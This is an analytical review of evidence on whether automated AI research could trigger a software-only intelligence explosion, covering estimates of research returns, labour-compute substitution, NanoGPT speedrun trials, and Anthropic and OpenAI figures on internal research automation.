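The conclusion changes little across Ho and Whitfill's range of weights. The final figure is 0.40 with a weight of 59% and 0.23 with a weight of 75%. With a weight of two-thirds, r would reach 1 with compute fixed only if software efficiency had risen more than thirtyfold a year, instead of threefold.

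Ho and Whitfill point out that the same cut applies to their estimates based on paper counts. Dividing by three lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Only the very top of the language-model interval stays above 1. A cut of that size assumes that paper counts measure all research effort, including compute. If they measure labour alone, the cut should be even larger, because compute has grown faster than staff. For OpenAI, r falls by a factor of four between the first and third rows of the table.

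The cut depends on how far labour can replace compute. Ho and Whitfill assume that extra researchers always help somewhat, even with no extra chips. If research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, a software explosion can't happen, whatever the value of r. The cut is too severe if researchers can find ways to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same division with rounder numbers in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assume that efficiency, staff and experiment compute have each tripled every year, so the ratio is 1 whatever weight compute has. This ratio is comparable to the second row, before any cut for fixed compute.

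Their figure may already be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort is therefore probably growing faster than when researchers estimated efficiency. Combining the old growth rate for effort with a new one for efficiency would overstate r.

### Which kind of efficiency?

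Most estimates of r use training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given standard. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends instead on inference efficiency, meaning how little compute a trained model needs to do a given task. Nobody knows whether the two have the same returns to research effort.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives most weight to inference. Its economic model, published in October, has a central r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The model compares efficiency with the growth of staff at leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year, and leaves out experiment compute. The result is therefore comparable to the 1.29 in the first row of the table above, and would fall by a similar amount if chips were fixed.

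Four measures of efficiency go into Tadepalli's estimate. The last column below shows what r would be if each were the only one.

| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing gains from hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed standard, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
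| Compute to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model training gains that are the same size at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The first measure has half the weight, and the others have a sixth each. Leaving out the last measure would raise the central estimate from 1.07 to 1.26. Its place in the average is debatable because it excludes every improvement that works better in larger training runs, and those account for most of the recorded progress. But a company with a fixed stock of chips can't keep making its training runs larger, so gains that don't depend on scale may be a better guide to how fast it can progress.

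The inference figure also has problems. Tadepalli derives it from the prices of a small set of models over about a year and a half, while the staff figures begin in late 2022. Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen by 9 to 900 times a year depending on the task, much faster than 3.2-fold. Analysts have to estimate how much of that drop came from better chips, thinner profit margins, or spending more on training to make models cheaper to run.

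Tadepalli also tested which uncertainties matter most by drawing random values for six quantities 200,000 times. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion happens, compared with 24% for knowing the other five quantities together. An explosion happened in 85% of the draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

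### Other errors and their direction

Growing compute biases the data both by letting a company run more experiments and by letting it train at larger scales. Researchers may have found easy improvements each time they reached a new scale, and with a fixed stock of chips they would have no new scale to explore. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. All this suggests that past data overstate r.

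Several omissions push estimates of r in the other direction. Most estimates count only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They leave out post-training, which includes later tuning, better prompting and software that lets a model use tools. According to Forethought, single post-training innovations have often been worth a fivefold increase in training compute on particular tasks, and occasionally a hundredfold. These gains raise r only if post-training keeps improving year after year. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency across all software rises tenfold a year. Combined with their figure for research effort, this would put r at about 2.1 before any reduction to account for fixed compute.

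Efficiency also doesn't capture abilities that earlier systems lacked. Forethought started from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision. It guessed that post-training and similar gains could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly double it again. In March 2025 this led it to a best guess of about 1 to 4, which it then lowered to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware.

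These adjustments are larger than the gap between most of the estimates and 1. After Ho and Whitfill's cut, r for language models is 0.63. Either one of Forethought's doublings would raise it to 1.26, and both together would raise it to 2.5. The cut is better supported, because it rests on spending data and an explicit assumption about how labour and compute combine, while the doublings are judgements about progress that nobody has measured well. On the measured evidence alone, r with a fixed stock of chips is more likely to be below 1 than above it, but the unmeasured progress should not be assumed to be zero.

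Counting research effort is difficult too, because ideas spread between fields. Modern language models use residual connections, which pass information around layers of a network. These drew heavily on work in computer vision, which a count of language-model papers misses. Ho and Whitfill suspect that effort has grown more slowly in academia than at AI companies. If so, including academic work would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. But academics rarely have enough compute to show that an idea works at the scale of the leading models, so their contribution may be small. Chan and colleagues conclude that the bias could go in either direction.

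The usual equation treats better researchers as if they were more researchers, which makes estimates of r too low if greater numbers can't replace great ability. But Ho and Whitfill note that output would probably have grown more slowly if researchers had measured it as intelligence instead of efficiency, which would lower the estimates.

### Is the feedback loop already strong enough?

All these estimates are about what would happen once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

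By their estimate, raising the score by one point takes a software gain of about 17%. If r is 1, each extra point must then raise research effort by about 15% to sustain the loop. To see how close companies are to that threshold, they compared two Anthropic models that are 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the more recent Claude Opus 4.8. AI's measured benefit to software engineers was roughly zero at the start of that period. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the required 15%.

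Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true gain per point was probably smaller. The figure is also an average over the whole period, and they think each point has recently been adding more. The loop could therefore cross the threshold before full automation, even though it has probably been below it on average since early 2025.

Tadepalli reaches a related result by splitting the condition in two. AI has to become efficient fast enough to expand the automated workforce, and take over new research tasks fast enough that the remaining human tasks don't slow overall progress. The second condition looks easier to meet, with a central value of 3.45 against a threshold of 1, although its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of the random draws, but Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion,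 since the ranges only reflect published disagreements. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws.

This approach is useful for the period before full automation but less suited to the period after it. The model always leaves some tasks to humans, and it treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient.

### Can human research predict AI research?

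Even a perfect estimate of r would describe the returns to human effort, and the critic who commented on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* doubts that these can predict the returns to AI effort. Besides learning from very few experiments, AI might invent theory fast enough to cover in a few years what would have taken humans a thousand. It might also train itself in mental skills that are useless at first but build on one another, as basic science does, and become powerful after very many steps.

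The post's author still expected early automated research to resemble human research, partly because humans would be managing it. The critic replied that people would learn little from an early failure to take off. If one generation of AI replaced human researchers without setting off an explosion, the next might still set one off. Companies would meanwhile be spending their growing revenues on chips, so a later explosion might no longer depend on software alone.

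A low return to research effort (r) can't rule out a later intelligence explosion. An r of 0.5 would be a reason to expect slow progress just after full automation, but not through every later generation of AI. A high r doesn't show that fast progress will last either, because returns can fall as researchers use up the best ideas. If superintelligence is many doublings away, data from human research therefore leave most of the period between full automation and superintelligence uncertain.

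The author also expected better data as AI takes over more research. Companies could then compare the progress they get from different amounts of AI labour, instead of inferring it from human researchers. Such data would partly address the critic's objection if the AI doing the work already had some of the abilities in question.

### Better ways to measure r

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of historical data will add little, and that researchers should run experiments. They propose three kinds:

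- Randomised compute budgets. A company or funder would give researchers different amounts of compute at random and compare how much each group improves the software. This would show directly how much progress depends on chips.
- Scaling studies. Researchers would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in much larger ones. If they usually do, a large automated workforce could make progress with cheap experiments.
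- Tests of algorithms and data. Researchers would vary one while holding the other fixed, to find out how much of past software progress came from better training data. A large share would make an explosion somewhat less likely, though AI can also generate and filter data.

Cost is the main obstacle. Testing whether a method works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford. Randomising budgets would mean giving some teams less compute than their managers think they should have.

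Cunningham and colleagues suggest two easier versions. A company could vary the amount of AI labour each team gets instead of moving people around. Easier still, it could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but from people who make these trade-offs every day.

Companies could also publish figures that many of them presumably already have. The most useful would be the growth of software efficiency since 2024 and how research spending is split between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI researchers. Without that data, nobody outside the companies can calculate how fast total research effort is growing now that AI does part of the work.

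Continued acceleration after chip supply levels off would also be strong evidence for an r above 1. But the world's stock of AI computing power is still more than doubling every year, so this evidence might not arrive until after full automation. The forum post also suggests watching for companies that keep up with rivals that have more compute, as Anthropic has in recent years. Its author rates this as medium-strength evidence that skilled labour can make up for having less compute.

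Evidence about future returns is harder to find. A steady interval between major inventions would suggest that ideas are not running out, but people often recognise such inventions only years later. In January 2026 the author expected reasonably decisive evidence about a software-driven takeoff by 2030. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, evidence in 2030 would come too late to serve as a warning.

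### The four tests

As an early sign, r does well on three of the four tests. People can estimate it before full automation, using data from human research. It has a direct causal link to the interval, at least while automated research resembles human research. However, a large initial speed-up could make the interval short even if r were below 1. Its value also helps distinguish between rival views, since an explosion requires an r above 1 and a fizzle requires an r below 1.

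Measurement error makes it hard to tell whether r is above 1. A study would need a standard error of about 0.12 to distinguish an r of 1.2 from an r of 1 with 95% confidence. Even for chess, which has the best data, the standard error was 0.15. For AI research, the choice of efficiency measure and the allowance for fixed compute can each change the estimate by a factor of three or more. Until companies release better data or run the experiments, forecasters have little basis for ruling out an r of either 0.5 or 2.

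## How much does software progress depend on compute for experiments?

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they train a model with it. A company that replaced its staff with a million AI researchers would therefore still be limited by its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that roughly half its compute that year went to research and development. If 2,000 human researchers shared half of those chips, each would have more than 400. A million AI researchers would have less than one each, and some of those chips would be used to run the researchers themselves.

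A larger workforce could also get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully, catching bugs earlier and stopping hopeless runs sooner. The more this work can make up for a shortage of chips, the less experiment compute will affect the time between automated AI research and superhuman systems.

### Two formulas for combining labour and compute

Economists call a formula that turns inputs into output a production function. Forecasts of AI research mostly use two. The simpler is the Cobb–Douglas function:

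research effort = compute^γ × labour^(1−γ)

The exponent γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. In this formula, extra labour always helps, but less than proportionally. Ho and Whitfill use this formula to lower r, the returns to research effort.

The second formula, called constant elasticity of substitution, allows labour and compute to replace each other more or less easily:

research effort = (γ × compute^ρ + (1−γ) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

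σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily a company swaps one input for the other when prices change. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ percent. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The formula becomes Cobb–Douglas when σ is 1. When σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

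The table shows new calculations of how research effort changes when labour grows but compute does not, with the two inputs weighted equally.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 times | 500 times |
| 2.58 (easy substitution) | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas, equal shares) | 3.2 times | 32 times |
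| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 (strict complements) | No change | No change |

The choice of elasticity matters moderately for a tenfold increase in labour and much more for the increases that full automation might bring. With Forethought's values, going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million speeds up software progress about 16-fold. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead of 1, the speed-up would be only 1.5-fold, and if it were 2.58, about 130-fold.

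The elasticity σ also determines how high r must be for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for each case. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's weight, which is 2 when the weights are equal and 3 when compute has a weight of two-thirds. If σ is below 1, no value of r is enough unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a human staff of constant size could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

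These conditions describe the very long run, and the boundary at σ = 1 matters less than they imply. When σ is below 1, extra labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling is twice the original effort when σ is 0.5, but about 270 times when σ is 0.89, and a company could make a great deal of progress before coming near the higher one.

### Two answers from the same four companies

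Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the companies responded by raising compute per employee by a larger factor than the relative price of compute fell, labour and compute are substitutes.

The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers come from a business database, and pay comes from financial statements where these exist and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute across companies and years, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

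The model has two versions. In the first, researchers need compute of any kind. In the second, they need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so the relevant input is research compute divided by training compute. The table gives the estimated elasticities, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Compute of any kind | Near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
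| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using only pay differences linked to local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first version implies that a large automated workforce could make up for scarce chips, while the second implies that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

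The two versions give opposite answers because compute got cheaper while frontier-size experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute halves while the largest training runs become four times as big, for example, a frontier-size run costs twice as much as before. In the first version, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it got cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. In the second, they spent a growing share on frontier-size experiments as these got more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

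Neither version is clearly right. The first has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the result, which should not have happened if the first version were correct. Its estimate is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu's description of their checks suggests, since calculating compute prices differently moves it from 2.58 to just below 1.

The second version has a more serious problem. In its data, research compute is always one-third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot. Using the wrong ratio would not harm the estimate if the true ratio were constant, but nobody has shown that it was. In a September 2026 paper that Whitfill and Wu contributed to, Cunningham and colleagues call the findings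 inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows with training compute.

### How much past progress depended on scale

If the best ideas pay off only in large training runs, researchers will have trouble finding them with small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated how common such ideas have been. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and ran experiments to try to explain that gain.

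The first experiments removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9 because the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

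They then trained models of different sizes to see whether any of the gains grew with scale. Most did not, but there were two exceptions:

- The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. To reach a modest standard, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a stricter standard, it needed 29 times as much. Extended to the largest training runs of 2023, the trend gives a gap of 352 times.
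- In 2022 DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study showed that developers should use more training data relative to the size of their models than an earlier rule recommended. By 2023 this was worth a factor of 3.7.

Together, the innovations account for a gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 scale, or 11.7 doublings. The two exceptions account for 10.4 of those doublings, or 88%. The rest account for a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years, or about 1.09-fold a year, which matches the lowest of the four efficiency measures behind Tadepalli's estimate of r.

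The exact share is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), so the figure of 352 comes from a very long extrapolation. It is also sensitive to how quickly the LSTM improves with size. The reconstruction falls short of the original 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. It stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and covers only the efficiency of the first phase of training. However, the two innovations still supplied most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction.

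The Transformer's advantage grew from about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels to about 350-fold at 2023 levels simply because training runs got bigger. A company with a fixed stock of chips would lose this kind of gain from its existing ideas if its training runs stopped growing. A new invention could still be worth a great deal, since the company would get its full benefit at the scale it had already reached.

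The second concerns discovery. Researchers limited to small runs might discard an idea that looks unimpressive or even harmful at that scale but could be valuable in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such ideas harder to find as well as harder to use.

### Ways to need less compute

The simplest way to save compute is to test an idea on small models and extrapolate. If researchers can learn enough from runs a thousandth of the frontier size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But human researchers already work this way, and in Whitfill and Wu's model a fixed gain from extrapolation changes neither the estimated elasticity nor the conditions for an intelligence explosion. For extrapolation to make an explosion more likely in that model, AI would have to keep getting better at it.

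Gundlach and colleagues could see the Transformer's growing advantage in models with only a few million parameters because they compared trends across sizes instead of results at one size. This suggests that small experiments can identify ideas that help more at larger scale, and a large automated workforce could run such experiments on thousands of ideas. But extrapolating from small models can mislead. The rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, before the Chinchilla rule, also came from extrapolating trends, and it was wrong partly because the models behind it were too small. The two rules gave similar results at the sizes first tested and diverged only in larger runs.

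Some research is cheap to test at any scale. In a July study of how well AI agents optimise training code, METR (2026) expects this to include methods for running models more efficiently, tuning them after the main training run and getting better answers out of them. By contrast, a company may have to spend millions of dollars on compute to find out whether a new method for the main training run works.

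AI could therefore speed up research that needs little compute long before research that needs a lot. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the model would still cost half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Some processes also have natural limits. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, further optimization can at most double its speed.

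Other ideas need no experiments. Researchers might use mathematical or conceptual work to choose which methods to try, or to rule out many that would fail. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* treats such success as only weak evidence that compute matters little, because AI might need a lot of compute to do the thinking. Careful checking may save compute more reliably. In one public contest, an AI system found that the software had been ignoring one of its settings for months without any human noticing.

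### What a small training contest can show

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Anyone can inspect the code behind each record, so the records form one of the few detailed public histories of AI research done with little compute.

In an April review of the contest, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. In October 2026, a single change reduced the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the method, which gives the model retrieved hints based on short sequences of text.

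Such gains show that there were still good ideas to find, even on a problem many people had already worked on. At least one idea has also been useful outside the contest. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, was invented for an early record and later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models.

The contest is weaker evidence that researchers can do without large amounts of compute. METR sorted the 31-fold gain by where the ideas came from:

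- Ideas taken directly from published papers or software contributed a factor of 6.7.
- Adaptations of existing work contributed a factor of 3.0.
- Ideas invented in the contest contributed a factor of 1.6.

Contestants could draw on research by others, some of whom had far more compute. They may also have tried many failed ideas that weren't recorded. The contest covers only one part of AI research, and it fixes the training data and the approximate size of the model.

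The largest doubt is whether the improvements work at other scales. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' paper, found similar gains in the contest's small and medium-sized models, though slightly larger in the small ones. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. Brunborg's hints may be an example, since a large model probably predicts common short sequences well without help. The follow-up also estimates that training at this scale became about 1.6 times more efficient each year from 2019 to 2026. An earlier estimate for language models across all scales was 2.8 times a year.

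AI agents' attempts at the contest provide more direct evidence about automated research. METR gave agents continuous access to four groups of H100 chips and had them start from a record of about 86 seconds. Although one test takes under two minutes, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most attempts, more than the agents' thinking. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful and that a better one would cost much less, so this share isn't fixed.

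The AI company Prime Intellect ran larger trials on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 test runs over two weeks and used some 14,000 chip-hours. The better agent cut the number of steps by 2%, from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a later trial of 18 models, in which each attempt had eight chips for up to eight days, or roughly 1,500 chip-hours. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, according to the company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

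A newer model thus got a better result with perhaps a ninth of the compute, as one would expect if more capable AI needs fewer experiments. But Fable 5 may have learned from records published in the meantime, so the comparison isn't clean. It also fell short of the best human record, closing 82% of the gap. Repeating the trial with new models on an unfamiliar problem would show whether the need for experiments falls as AI improves.

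### Where companies' compute goes

Companies use most of their research and development compute for work other than the training runs that produce their released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the split for three companies.

| Company and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
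| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of OpenAI's spending paid for experiments, synthetic training data, models that were never released and other research. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, so they probably made up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Even so, OpenAI's figures are hard to reconcile with the assumption in Whitfill and Wu's data that research used only a third as much compute as training.

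Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies value them, but not that they are irreplaceable. The share of spending that goes to compute indicates compute's weight, γ, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation. Estimating the elasticity requires data on how that share changes when prices change, which a single year's budget doesn't provide.

The split also indicates how much compute a company could redirect to experiments if it suddenly had a million AI researchers. Cancelling all its final training runs would have given OpenAI only about 11% more compute for other research in 2024. Closing its products would have freed much more. At the split Epoch AI estimates for 2025, that could have doubled OpenAI's research compute, but the company would have lost the revenue that helps pay for chips.

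OpenAI's total compute more than quadrupled during 2025, so its research compute probably at least doubled, even though research received a smaller share than in 2024. Growth this large is a reason to take seriously the claim that experiment compute, more than AI labour, explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

Companies now also use research compute to run AI researchers, which leaves less for experiments. Under a Cobb–Douglas production function with equal weights on the two uses, a company with a fixed stock of compute would do best to split it evenly between them. Tadepalli leaves modeling this split to future work.

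### Signs to watch

The forum post on software-only takeoff lists several observations that would suggest experiments need little compute, and counts two as strong evidence. The first is important discoveries by groups with few chips, such as universities, or Chinese companies if export controls really limit their supply. The second is methods from small experiments that then work in large models. Muon is already an example, though one success is weak evidence of how often this happens.

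Discoveries by groups with few chips are harder to interpret, because a leading company may have made the same discovery earlier and kept it secret. A company with little compute can also keep up by copying. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to train its own. Ideas that the leading companies adopt from outside are more informative, because those companies are unlikely to adopt something they already had.

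Changes in how companies divide their research compute could also reveal the elasticity. As AI labour gets cheaper, a company should spend a growing share of its budget on AI labour if it can replace experiments, and on experiments if it can't. The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months, which fits the first pattern. But it would probably have risen in either case, because it started very low and AI became much more useful over that period. The trend will be stronger evidence once AI labour is a large part of the budget.

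### Experiment compute and the four tests

The need for experiment compute strongly affects how long automated AI research would take to reach superhuman systems. It influences both how much progress speeds up at full automation and whether it can keep accelerating afterwards. Measuring it would also help decide between rival views, because people who expect a software explosion must believe that researchers can learn enough from the chips they already have, and many sceptics believe they can't. Companies could measure this need before full automation, but outsiders have to infer it from prices and incomplete budgets.

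This indicator does worst on measurement error. The two main estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, 2.58 and roughly zero, lead to opposite conclusions about whether compute will limit progress, and the available data aren't enough to show which is right. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheap survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, but it may not help much. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and no manager could guess precisely enough to distinguish these cases. With ten times the labour, effort would rise 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold or 4.6-fold, so a company would learn far more by giving every team the same number of chips and some teams ten times as many AI agents as others.

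## How much of the research work at AI companies does AI do, and how much does it speed up researchers?

By the summer of 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code and leading about a quarter of its research work. How much this speeds up researchers is far less certain. Estimates from 2026 range from 1.3 times to 12 times, partly because the data is weak and partly because people confuse four measures that can differ enormously.

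| Measure | What it counts | Recent figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of code | Lines of approved code that AI wrote | Over 80% (Anthropic, May 2026) |
| Share of tasks | Research work that AI leads while people supervise | About 26% (Anthropic, August 2026) |
| Share of working time or spending | What agents use, next to what staff use | 3.1 days of agent work per day of human work (OpenAI, August 2026) |
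| Labour uplift | How many times more work researchers get done because of AI | 1.3 to 12, depending on the method |

Only labour uplift appears directly in the forecasting models. The other three are easier to measure, so companies publish them more often.

### Why a large share can mean a small speed-up

If AI does a share p of a researcher's work instantly and the researcher does the rest at the old pace, the researcher gets 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as much done. That is only 1.35 times as much when AI does 26% of the work, and five times as much when it does 80%.

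This is the best case, because it leaves out the time people spend giving instructions and checking results. The last column of the table assumes that supervising a task takes a fifth as long as doing it.

| Share of work AI does | Output if AI needs no supervision | Output if supervision takes a fifth of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26% | 1.35 times | 1.26 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.7 times |
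| 80% | 5 times | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 4.2 times |
| 100% | Unlimited | 5 times |

Raising AI's share of the work from 80% to 95% quadruples output in the middle column but increases it by only half in the last column. So once AI does most of the work, output depends more on how much time people spend supervising than on any further rise in AI's share.

The share of code that AI writes exaggerates the speed-up further, because coding is only part of research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI does 80% of it, AI does 40% of the job. Even if supervising the AI takes no time, the researcher's output rises only 1.67-fold.

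The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever now takes less time. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so nobody would have done it. Extra work like this raises AI's share of the tasks a great deal but raises useful output much less, since people had left the work undone partly because it mattered less than their other projects.

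### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, AI wrote more than 80% of the code that the company's engineers merged, meaning approved and added to its codebase. The share was a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes experimental code and short scripts. The 80% figure probably understates AI's share of production code, because the company can't trace every line to its author and some of the remainder was generated automatically by other software.

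The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after the number had stayed flat for four years. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the following spring.

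Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced the R&D Automation Index, a measure of research work as a whole. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works entirely on its own. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned it a level.

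In August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means level 4, at which a person sets a broad goal and supervises while the AI does most of the work. For example, an engineer can give Claude the error report from a failed data pipeline and tell it to fix the problem. Claude then finds the cause, writes and tests a fix, reruns the pipeline and reports what it changed. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, and none of it reached level 5.

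The index comes closer to what forecasters need than a count of code does, but it relies on AI to judge AI. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, Anthropic acknowledges that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective, and that comparisons between companies would need a common method and outside checks. Most of the work lies just below that line, so the 26% could rise sharply if the raters became slightly more generous, without any change in how people work.

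OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) focuses on how much its researchers use agents. Until June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days a year, that comes to $150,000 and $1.75 million, so the heaviest users' AI may already cost more than their salaries.

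OpenAI would be getting 4.1 times as much research labour as its staff provide if an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, but the company's other data suggest that an agent's hour is worth much less. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The use of agents grew in every category of research work between January and August, especially in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

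Some of the gains come from removing delays. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions because researchers were taking their problems to agents instead. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had much more computing power by then, so the number would probably have risen anyway.

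According to figures OpenAI published in November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models. A researcher whose job includes both kinds of task will gain much less than the 79% figure suggests.

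### Trials and surveys of researchers

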